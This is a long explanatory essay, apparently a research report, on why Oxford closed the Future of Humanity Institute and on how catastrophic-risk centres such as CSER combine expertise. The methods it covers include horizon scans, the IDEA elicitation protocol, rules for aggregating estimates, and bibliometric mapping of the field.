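Ough writes that the university banned the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring in late 2020. In its closure statement, the institute says that the faculty froze both hiring and fundraising, starting in 2020. The hiring ban also covered research scholars, although the institute's old website had advertised places for a second cohort, likely to start in spring 2021.

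FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception, but it still shrank quickly because its contracts were short. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had held several of its senior operations posts, left that month, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator for a fraction of the hours Singh had worked. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In 2022 FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

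Every former member of staff who spoke to Ough believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to stifle FHI's work. The faculty has not explained its reasons in public, so this remains a suspicion. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who commented on Sandberg's report, thought a ban on fundraising sounded "extremely unusual". A former FHI researcher recalls that the hiring freeze applied to FHI in particular, and that another institute in the same faculty kept recruiting. If so, the freeze was probably not just one of the many that employers imposed during the pandemic.

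FHI tried to bypass the faculty by getting Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to ask the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received, which is unsurprising, since a donor was in effect asking the vice-chancellor to overrule a faculty.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. His letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to staff and some of FHI's allies, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to spend time communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the philosophy faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set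 us back administratively by about a year".

### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email" on Twitter. In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom had written to the Extropians' mailing list during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. As an example of a blunt sentence he liked, he wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and added that he thought it was true. He said this did not mean he disliked Black people, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the sentence. By his own account he apologised within 24 hours. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found the email many years later, and Bostrom published it himself when he learned it was about to come out.

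In the new apology, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email. He called it unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive".

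The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but according to Ough the university refused to talk to them because the institute's future was a matter for Bostrom, as its director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to his duties.

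### Failed plans and closure

FHI's senior staff spent these last years looking for a way to save it. Under one plan, Bostrom would have remained in charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI might also have joined one of Oxford's colleges or left the university, but its staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. A move to the Faculty of Physics, which was also discussed, sounds like the most promising option, because physics departments are used to large research groups funded by grants. Those discussions failed, and staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotage, though neither Ough nor Sandberg gives any evidence for this.

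In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The news seems not to have reached everyone at the institute. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute the following month. According to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, Bostrom then resigned from the university.

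In its statement, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, after such consideration, "the decision was made" to close FHI. It recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not say who had made the decision or what was wrong with the existing structure.

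### A clash over what counts as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had little regard for the institute.

When FHI researchers spoke to Parliament or Toby Ord advised the United Nations, the faculty gained little that would impress other philosophers. Commenters on Sandberg's report argued about whether FHI had added to Oxford's prestige or taken from it. Cotton-Barratt answered that FHI had taken prestige from Oxford but would give back more in the longer run. If he was right, the faculty would have had to wait years for the benefits, while the drawbacks were immediate.

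A low opinion of FHI's research was not necessarily narrow-minded. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of it was low quality and perhaps even harmed the understanding of global risk. Cremer thinks FHI was wrong to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks instead of studying the institutions that produce them all. Others rate the work much more highly. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thinks some of FHI's AI forecasts are out of date, but he credits Bostrom and FHI with backing up their public prominence with significant research.

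The timing is a problem for this explanation. FHI said from the start that it would study big questions in unusual ways, and the faculty tolerated this for fifteen years. The disagreement did grow as FHI became famous and won money with fewer conditions, which reduced its need to publish in ordinary journals. But differing standards better explain why the faculty had little reason to make an effort for FHI than why it imposed a freeze in 2020.

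Oxford does not seem to have closed FHI because of its subject, since the faculty was evidently willing to host work on the future of AI. Within four months of the closure, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough infers that the university designed the lab to replace FHI, with new staff and more classical philosophy.

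### Management and neglected relations

The case against FHI's management comes largely from people who admired the institute. Sandberg writes, "We did not invest enough in university politics", and admits that FHI several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism before FHI closed, in a letter he hoped would help the institute improve. These critics all had reasons to blame Oxford instead, so their admissions deserve some weight.

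Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011 and dealt with the faculty on its behalf, is the harshest of the three. Commenting on Sandberg's report, he said he would expect "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship to be the biggest single cause of the outcome. He has said that when he joined FHI, its staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly to go through FHI's plans, and found that nearly everything it wanted was possible if it followed the right procedure or told the right person in advance. The administrator had been short-tempered largely because FHI's shortcuts made extra work for him. After the meetings began, he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife stuck at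 an airport.

This episode is the closest thing to an experiment in FHI's dispute with the faculty, because FHI changed only how much attention it paid to the faculty's office and the problem largely went away. Some of the friction people blamed on Oxford's rules may therefore have come from not knowing them. But this happened years before the freeze, under a different faculty chair, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that by the end the two sides may have been too hostile for the same approach to work.

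Bostrom's way of working made the neglect more likely. He protected his quiet time as closely as his researchers'. Singh, who was his executive assistant for part of her five years at the institute, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. By all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty. Cremer calls his stubbornness a good quality in a philosopher but a poor one in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics.

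FHI also did not adapt its internal organisation as it grew. It held very few planning meetings and gave little weight to structure or hierarchy. Four people can work like that, but forty need someone to handle a steady stream of contracts, visas, expenses and visitors, and to know which forms the faculty needs and when. Sandberg thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to make this change. Ó hÉigeartaigh particularly objects to FHI praising staff for working absurd hours instead of fixing the problem that made those hours necessary.

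Flynn disagrees with most of this and wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and Bostrom said that by 2019 or 2020 there were new rules and procedures "to throw sand into the gears". He now wishes he had shut FHI down himself then. A former colleague described Bostrom as an extreme stickler for rules, which does not fit the view that he thought himself above them.

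Both accounts could be true of different years. FHI's bad habits in the early 2010s could have exhausted the faculty's patience. A new chair could then have inherited the quarrel and responded with tighter rules, which FHI's staff saw as an attack. But FHI had more to lose than the faculty, because it could not hire anyone without Oxford. The responsibility for maintaining the relationship therefore fell mainly on FHI, however unreasonable the faculty may have been.

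### Damage to reputation

The email scandal is unlikely to have been the main cause of FHI's closure, though readers could easily conclude that it was from the headline of a report in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, and about two years before FTX collapsed. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a person whom reviewers had consulted before the controversy about FHI's position in Oxford wrote that relations with the faculty and university were "already highly dysfunctional".

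Bostrom told Ough that he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and that it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him. The answer may well be true, but Oxford had cleared Bostrom over the email in August and would find it awkward to say that it had closed his institute for the same reason.

The scandal could still have ruined FHI's chances of finding another faculty or college to take it in. In 2023 any possible host would have had to explain to its own members why it was taking on a director under investigation. Bostrom could not take part in talks on FHI's behalf while he was suspended, and the faculty announced the end of the contracts only a few months after he came back. This is a plausible guess, but no public document shows that a possible host withdrew because of the email.

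### Limited administrative capacity

Bostrom says the university told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. No other reason from Oxford has become public, and this one is second-hand.

There is independent support for the administrative explanation. Sandberg writes that the faculty's limited capacity for hiring was already preventing FHI from spending Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant before the freeze began. Most permanent posts in a philosophy faculty need an appointment panel only once in several decades. FHI used short contracts, so it was always recruiting, often from abroad or from other disciplines. One such institute could take up more of a small office's time than all the philosophers together.

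Lack of capacity explains the faculty's decisions in 2020 better than its decision to end the contracts in late 2023. In 2020 an overworked faculty could reasonably have told its busiest institute to stop growing, and it might have seen little point in more donations while so much of the last grant was unspent. By late 2023 FHI had been shrinking for three years and must have taken far less work to run than in 2019, yet the faculty ended the contracts then, and it soon had room for a new AI lab. A donor as rich as Open Philanthropy could also presumably have paid for more administrators. There is no record of whether FHI offered this and the faculty refused.

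Administrative capacity also depends on how well an institute and its host get on. Staff have to spend time on every missing risk assessment or forgotten SIM card, and a dispute between the institute and its host takes much longer to deal with. The same office did much more for FHI when Ó hÉigeartaigh met the head of administration once a month.

The most likely explanation is that the institute grew faster than its own management or the faculty's office could handle, and had not built up the goodwill to get through the resulting trouble. By its own standards of good work, the faculty had little reason to keep trying. The scandal of 2023 then made it harder for the institute to find another home. Ord told the remaining staff, at a pub gathering they called FHI's wake, that its death had been "overdetermined".

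### The Global Priorities Institute

The same faculty also hosted the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, which had many of the same interests as FHI. GPI studied how to do the most good, and its topics included existential risk, AI, the long-term future and the possibility of conscious machines. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its first director, and its staff included Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. From 2021 it had offices in the same building as FHI. If the faculty objected to longtermism or to effective altruists, GPI should have had similar difficulties.

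GPI seems to have faced far fewer restrictions, at least while FHI was in trouble. According to the former FHI researcher who described the freeze, GPI could still recruit long after FHI had to stop. Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth £2.395 million for GPI's operating costs, to go partly through Oxford University. FHI had also depended on Open Philanthropy, so the faculty probably didn't ban fundraising because of the donor.

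Much of the Global Priorities Institute's output would look normal to any philosophy department. Its closing page lists articles by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the best-known journals in the discipline. Some are on topics that FHI might have chosen. Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism", for example, is about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain but modest one. David Thorstad criticised some of the field's main arguments in "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", which, like Wilkinson's paper, appeared in *Ethics*. A philosopher who thought the subject overblown could still have judged these papers by the usual standards.

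GPI also combined fewer disciplines, working in philosophy, economics and psychology but not in engineering or biology. It trained young economists in a programme whose alumni went on to places such as Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and MIT, which any economics department would count as a success. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt credits Greaves with building a community of academics in philosophy and economics. Vivalt came on leave from the University of Toronto. FHI had found it almost impossible to make senior appointments from outside philosophy, though it is easier to bring in a professor on leave than to create a permanent post.

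The comparison with GPI weakens the idea that Oxford's rules made an institute like FHI impossible. It supports both of the other explanations, a clash of standards and neglected relations with the faculty, but it can't distinguish between them, because GPI did more conventional research and also appears to have got on better with the faculty. GPI probably also made fewer demands on the faculty's office. A centre that needs agronomists and engineers could not simply copy GPI, since philosophers could judge its work easily largely because it stayed close to their own subject.

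GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025, seven years after it opened and about fifteen months after FHI. Ough, writing in 2024 and 2025, had described it as the institute that survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. GPI gave no reason on its closing page, and mentioned neither the faculty nor a shortage of funds. Its closure is therefore not evidence that the faculty was hostile to such institutes, but GPI can no longer be cited as proof that conventional research and good relations are enough to keep one open. By the time GPI closed, MacAskill and Ord were working together at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit with no affiliation to the university.

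## How people from different disciplines work on one problem

Staff at the Global Priorities Institute could usually judge one another's papers, but a centre that wants to estimate the deaths from a nuclear famine needs a single answer from people who cannot check each other's work. FHI tried to get such answers mainly through conversation, while CSER has made more use of formal procedures with anonymous scores.

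### Conversations at a whiteboard

FHI's main seminar room had large whiteboards, which Sandberg calls the "shared brains of FHI". Most of the institute's meetings were to discuss ideas or present research, often informally, and somebody often drew Sandberg into a conversation before he reached his office. In April 2008, the year of his paper with Ord and Hillerbrand on collider safety, he filled a board with estimates of how fast a strangelet or a black hole could grow inside a planet.

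Discussion of this kind could improve a long piece of work well before publication. While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, a study group at FHI discussed the draft, and its members wrote separate papers. FHI also gave an early manuscript to attendees at its AI conference in January 2011, three years before the book came out. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new AI company. Some meetings had a more definite output, such as a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), which led to a technical roadmap the next year.

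Working through informal conversation takes little organising, and it suits a problem that nobody knows how to tackle yet, because people don't have to agree on a procedure first. It works less well as a group grows. Four people can form six pairs and forty can form 780, so at FHI's peak nobody could have kept up with everybody by chatting. FHI let its staff set up their own largely autonomous subgroups on subjects such as biosafety and population ethics, which made it easy to start new work. But with so few planning meetings, whether a biologist heard about a useful argument from the population ethicists must have depended a lot on chance conversations, such as those at lunch.

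Conversation also depends on people being in the same place. The pandemic sent FHI's staff home, and the building they moved to in 2021 had no whiteboards as good as the old ones. A conversation leaves outsiders little to check. If five people at a whiteboard settle on a risk of 10 per cent, a reader cannot tell whether all five believed it or four of them deferred to the most senior. CSER's procedures at least record what each person thought.

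### Horizon scans

A horizon scan is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could become important. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of such methods in research on invasive species, points out that a survey of what people already worry about does not count as one. CSER borrowed its procedure from the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland, who had adapted the Delphi technique. In that technique, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and then answer again.

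Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, describe the scan that CSER ran on the engineering of living things:

1. Each of 27 participants, from the natural and social sciences, engineering, the humanities, industry and security, sent in two to five short descriptions of issues. The organisers wanted issues of similar breadth, so they circulated one topic framed at five levels. Research that could be used for harm as well as good was too broad, and a single symposium about it was too narrow. Changes in the rules for experiments that give pathogens new abilities were about right.
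2. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 70 issues, and removed the proposers' names. Everyone then scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact on society, and noted whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each participant's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that participant's scores varied. Someone who averages 700 with a standard deviation of 100 and gives an issue 800 counts the same as someone who averages 300 with a standard deviation of 50 and gives it 350.
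4. The highest-scoring issues went onto a shortlist of 34. Participants could rescue issues that were about to drop out, and they saved two.
5. Two or three participants looked into each shortlisted issue. They were generally not experts on it and had not proposed it.
6. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed every issue in turn, and each person scored it again in private.
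7. The organisers took the 20 highest scores. After a final discussion the group merged two issues and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered off the subject.

The fifth step is the cleverest for work across disciplines. A lawyer might have to read up on engineered photosynthesis and then defend an opinion of it in front of a plant scientist. The lawyer has no stake in the idea, and the plant scientist is there to correct mistakes.

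The output was 20 short summaries, on subjects such as human genome editing, corporate espionage and drugs made in plants. Wintle and colleagues did not rank them because the scores were so close. The participants did not agree much. Their first scores reached 0.15 on a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Wintle and colleagues call this substantial, and it is far more than chance would produce. But the typical correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.11, and the correlation was statistically significant for only 23 per cent of pairs, so a different group of 27 people might well have chosen a rather different list.

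A repeat of the exercise gives some support to this worry. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) recruited 38 people from 13 countries for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, and half of the participants were new. They cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20, and the final list differed substantially from that of the first exercise. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to the new participants, a wider definition of bioengineering and three years of new research. The wider definition cannot explain much of the difference, since only two of the 20 new issues would have fallen outside the old one. It is not known how much of the remaining difference came from changes in the science and how much from changes in the panel.

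The emphasis on novelty is awkward for a centre that studies catastrophes. In 2017 the participants left out the extreme risks from small malicious groups because people in the field already knew about them, and they left out some other possibilities as too improbable or too distant. A scan is therefore not a list of the worst dangers, and Wintle and colleagues warn against reading it as one. In 2020 the organisers added "devil's advocates", citing the concern that most forecasting methods are bad at finding unlikely events with very large effects.

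Kemp and colleagues mention several of the 20 issues chosen in 2017 that soon became important. The researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. Field trials of plants with improved photosynthesis produced about 20 per cent more plant matter. Many of the first Covid-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms that developers had built for other diseases. However, the 2017 group had listed such platforms among the issues that would be most relevant in more than ten years, and the pandemic arrived in about two. Kemp and colleagues don't count the issues that did not become important, so these examples don't show how good the choices were overall.

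Conservation scientists have done a fuller check of their own annual scans, which began in 2009. After ten years, they reviewed the 15 topics in the first scan. They judged that five had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one little effect, while three had not emerged. This is a decent record, but they did not compare it with a list that one well-read ecologist could have written quickly.

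The scans cost so little that they only have to be slightly better than such a list to be worth doing. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) puts the total annual budget at £9,000, which presumably leaves out most of the participants' time. The series is still going, and *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 26 people who scored 96 issues, discussed 35 and chose 15.

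### Asking experts for numbers

A centre can use a horizon scan to decide what to look at, but the famine project also needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much soot a particular war would produce. A group can estimate such numbers using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which developed from the Delphi technique.

A facilitator recruits a varied group. Each member investigates the question alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the bounds. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 20 million tonnes of soot, with bounds of 10 and 40 million and 60 per cent confidence. To compare this with other people's answers, the facilitator widens the bounds to 80 per cent confidence by multiplying each bound's distance from the best estimate by 80/60. The new bounds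 are about 7 and 47 million tonnes.

The members then see one another's answers without names and discuss them. They are supposed to share evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes this as one of the protocol's safeguards, along with measures to stop dominant people from swaying the rest. Everyone then makes a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines the estimates mathematically.

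### Why the averaging rule matters

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that a war between India and Pakistan would put more than 30 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and their second answers are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 per cent. The mean is 11.6 per cent, the median (the middle answer) is 5 per cent, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers' product) is about 5.3 per cent. If exceeding 30 million tonnes would cause a famine that killed a billion people, the expected deaths from this outcome would be 116 million using the mean and 50 million using the median.

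The rules also respond differently when one expert moves:

| Rule | The five answers above | Highest answer is 80% instead of 40% | Lowest answer is 0.001% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean | 5.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

The mean, the geometric mean and the median are all reasonable ways to combine experts' estimates of a risk. If each expert is equally likely to have the right analysis, the mean follows from ordinary probability theory, just as the formula of Ord and colleagues weights the risk by the chance that an analysis is sound. The geometric mean makes more sense if experts tend to be wrong by some factor, so that ten times too high is as bad as ten times too low, but a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. The median is the safest choice if an outlying estimate is probably a mistake.

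In a group of people from different disciplines, the outlying answer may instead come from the only person who knows the subject. For example, the answer of 40 per cent might come from a fire scientist, and the others from a military analyst, a climate modeller, an agronomist and an economist. The median would be the same for any answer of 5 per cent or more from the fire scientist, so her expertise would be largely lost. The mean would give her answer a lot of weight, but it would do the same for a wild guess from the economist. No formula can distinguish these cases, so the discussion before the second estimate probably matters more in a mixed group than in one where everybody has the same training.

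The IDEA protocol normally combines experts' answers by averaging their lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds separately, with equal weight for each expert. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials on rare diseases, describes this method as easy to use and interpret. The guide also cites mixed evidence on whether averaging does as well as turning each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and pooling the distributions.

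### Does discussion help?

In the most useful test, described in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements that monitoring teams would soon make on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. These included water temperatures and the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups and ran the exercise over five weeks by conference call, email and electronic forms. They later checked 13 of the predictions.

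Averaging clearly reduced error. Before any discussion, the typical group had an error score of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the typical individual. After discussion, the scores fell to 0.027 and 0.035, and six of the eight groups had lower scores than three-quarters of the individuals.

The effect of discussion was smaller and less certain. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Individuals typically improved about two-thirds of the estimates they changed, but when a group's average moved, it got closer to the truth only about 52 per cent of the time. The groups' 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 69 per cent of the time before the discussion and 77 per cent after it, a difference of one question out of 13. The study had no control group that revised its answers without talking, so some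 of the gain may have come from thinking again.

Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated that a diver towed behind a boat would see 60 starfish in two minutes, apparently confusing the number of starfish with the percentage of coral cover on the reef. The participant corrected the estimate to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Another had been mistaken about where the reef was. People from different disciplines are more likely to read a question differently, so discussion may help them more than it helped this group of mostly ecologists, though the experiment did not test that.

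Hemming and colleagues also found that nobody could pick the best forecasters in advance. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise usefully predicted accuracy. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the ranges women gave with 80 per cent confidence contained the truth 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for men. The women's ranges were slightly wider. A director who fills a panel with famous people is therefore probably not choosing well. Panellists may still need some knowledge of the subject, since most of the participants knew something about the sea.

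Combining all 58 people gave no better results than the average group of five to nine. A standard formula suggests why. If everyone's errors are equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then n people are worth this many fully independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure, like the 0.1 below), seven people are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 58 are equivalent to only 3.2. If seven people from different disciplines had errors with a correlation of just 0.1, they would be equivalent to 4.4 independent people, more than the group of 58. This is probably the best theoretical reason for mixing disciplines in a panel. But the formula assumes that everyone is about equally accurate, so it fails if, for example, the philosophers are guessing about soot.

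All this evidence comes from questions whose answers could be checked. The monitoring teams had settled the reef questions within about seven months. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by the protocol's developers, also reports good predictions of which research findings other scientists would manage to repeat. No one will know soon whether 5 or 12 per cent was the better estimate for the soot, and ideally no one ever will. A centre can use the protocol to get an honest summary of what its experts believe, but cannot assume that it will be as accurate as the starfish estimates were.

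### A shared bibliography

Another approach is to bring together the published evidence rather than the people. Relevant papers are scattered across journals in volcanology, economics, medicine and many other fields, so no researcher can keep up by reading their usual journals. Gorm Shackelford and co-authors, many of them from CSER, built a bibliography called TERRA to deal with this. Beard and Hobson (2024) describe it as a partly automated tool for reviewing literature in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection of research from the centre.

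A "living" bibliography of research on catastrophic risk grows as new papers come out. Volunteers read the summaries of papers and mark whether each one is relevant. A machine-learning program uses these labels to predict which new papers are relevant, so people have fewer to read.

Recall and precision measure how well a tool like this works. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that it finds, and precision is the share of the papers it picks that are relevant. Suppose 1,000 new papers appear in a month and 50 of them are relevant. A tool with a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent would pick 150 papers, of which 45 are relevant. A person would have 850 fewer summaries to read but would miss five relevant papers.

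For research across disciplines, it matters a great deal which relevant papers a search program misses. A program trained on volunteers' choices will tend to find papers that resemble the ones they already recognised. It could miss a paper on how deep water pipes freeze, which may never mention catastrophe but could supply what a study of nuclear winter lacks. Having volunteers from many fields would help, and so would checking a random sample of the papers that the program rejects. Otherwise, a high overall recall could hide very poor results in one discipline.

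CSER has developed other shared tools. The MOROS dataset records how long political states have lasted, for research on the collapse of societies. In ParEvo, a group writes branching stories about the future, develops some of them further and then evaluates the results. ParEvo produces possibilities rather than probabilities, so it is closer to a horizon scan than to the IDEA protocol.

### The "Science of Global Risk" programme

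CSER has also tried to combine its methods into one approach. According to Beard's *Afterword* (2023), the centre's "Science of Global Risk" programme aimed to develop and refine a systematic way to identify, understand, manage and reduce catastrophic risks. The programme held an international conference in 2020 to survey others' work, and many of the sessions became chapters of a book.

Half of the book's ten chapters cover the field and its methods, and the rest cover sources of risk, from volcanoes to military uses of AI. The authors and editors include engineers, volcanologists, economists, lawyers, philosophers and NASA's Planetary Defense Officer. Beard, who works at CSER, sees a shift across the chapters from single hazards towards the weaknesses in society that make hazards so harmful. Not everyone in the field agrees about its methods.

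As a way of getting people to work together, this has much the same limits as the conference and book that FHI produced in 2008. A better sign of success would be a result that no contributor could have reached alone.

### Joint work and separate specialists

CSER has done some research of this kind. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole mapped active volcanoes alongside important factories and transport routes. They concluded, in Beard and Hobson's summary, that a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do global harm. Someone who ranked volcanoes only by the size of their eruptions would miss this, and so would an economist who did not know where the active volcanoes were. Another good example is the correction that Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, made to the collider safety argument.

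These are selected successes, however, and it is hard to know how many joint projects produced nothing. A result that draws on two fields also does not always need specialists from both, since a volcanologist could have looked up the trade routes. For another chapter in the anthology, three researchers reviewed published work extensively and built one large diagram of causes and effects linking climate change to food shortages and social collapse. In effect, separate specialists had done the original research and a small team connected it.

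More general research on groups gives some reason for optimism. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews experiments in which small groups did many kinds of task, including brainstorming, mathematics and moral reasoning. Some groups were better at nearly everything, and a single factor explained 43 per cent of the differences in performance. How members interacted, such as whether they spoke about equally often, mattered more than how clever they were individually.

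Yang and Sandberg also cite abundant evidence that groups with varied knowledge and ways of thinking do better than uniform ones, though the members need to share a goal. The studies conflict on whether members should talk to each other. Talking can spread good information, but it can also make everyone's errors more alike. By the formula above, discussion helps if it reduces each person's errors by more than it raises the correlation between those errors.

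Most of this research does not directly test whether specialists do better work together or separately, which is what a centre needs to know. The reef experiment compared groups with individuals, and the general research compared varied groups with uniform ones, often in laboratories or computer models. A direct test would take a question that involves several fields and whose answer will be known within a year, such as how a sudden ban on rice exports would affect hunger in a particular country. Some teams would work on it together, while in others each specialist would do their own part and pass on the results. A centre could run this test for about the cost of a few horizon scans, and would learn more from it than from further argument about the value of interdisciplinary research.

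### AI tools in 2025 and 2026

People who do this sort of work already use AI for the early stages. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), 60 to 69 per cent of participants used it for tasks such as summarising data, scanning for new issues and grouping them. According to the full report (World Economic Forum, 2025), users mainly value the time AI saves, but many worry about the quality of its output, including invented facts.

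Some researchers go further and use language models in place of the experts. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a panel made up entirely of models, which discussed the future of generative AI. Unlike human panellists, the models do not get tired of answering questions. But they had biases, lacked information from after their training data ended, and gave results that depended on how the exercise began. Today's models are much more capable and can search for recent information, so at least the gap in their knowledge should be smaller now.

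The bigger problem with a panel of models is that its members may all make the same mistakes. If 100 simulated experts run on one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. Asking the model to play an agronomist and then an economist changes what it talks about, but may not change the correlation much. Amlin had the same worry about insurers who share one catastrophe model. Using models from several companies would probably help, although they are trained on much of the same text.

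AI seems more promising as a way to widen a human group's search. In a 2026 comparison, AI agents named many consequences of new technology that spread through whole systems. Human experts named fewer risks, which were typically less systemic but rated more likely. A horizon scan could use both, with AI adding to the long list and people deciding what to keep. AI could also help at the investigation stage, where a crop scientist has a few weeks to learn an unfamiliar subject and an expert in the room can catch the mistakes.

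So far these tools have not replaced large human panels, even for questions about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from around the world.

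## Whether the work adds up to a research field

Horizon scans and expert panels bring people from different disciplines together for a few weeks or months. A research field lasts longer, because its members read one another's papers, build on them and roughly agree on what makes a good one. In a 2025 literature review, Jehn and colleagues tried to find out how far this describes work on catastrophic risk. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for every document containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437.

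### Ten clusters of papers

To see which documents belonged together, the team used bibliographic coupling, which counts two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference adds less to the link if many other documents cite it too. Suppose two papers have two references in common: Bostrom's 2002 paper, which 400 documents in the collection cite, and a crop model, which only four cite. (These numbers are invented.) The strength of the link is:

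1/400 + 1/4 = 0.2525

Nearly all of it comes from the crop model. This is sensible because two papers that use the same crop model are probably about similar things, whereas almost anyone who writes about existential risk might cite Bostrom for a definition.

A program then sorted the documents into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Roughly half of the documents had no connection to the main group and dropped out. The team also removed clusters that most of its members thought irrelevant, such as documents about the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the total, in ten clusters:

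| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, duties to future generations |
| Artificial intelligence | Extinction risk, nearer-term harms, the ethics of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, risky responses |
| Governance | Global institutions, innovation, cooling the planet artificially |
| Pandemics | Covid-19, public attitudes to risk, diseases from animals |
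| Transhumanism | Whether altering human beings would raise or lower the risk |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people without sunlight or electricity, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Interacting hazards, supply chains, regulating new technology |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge unprecedented events |
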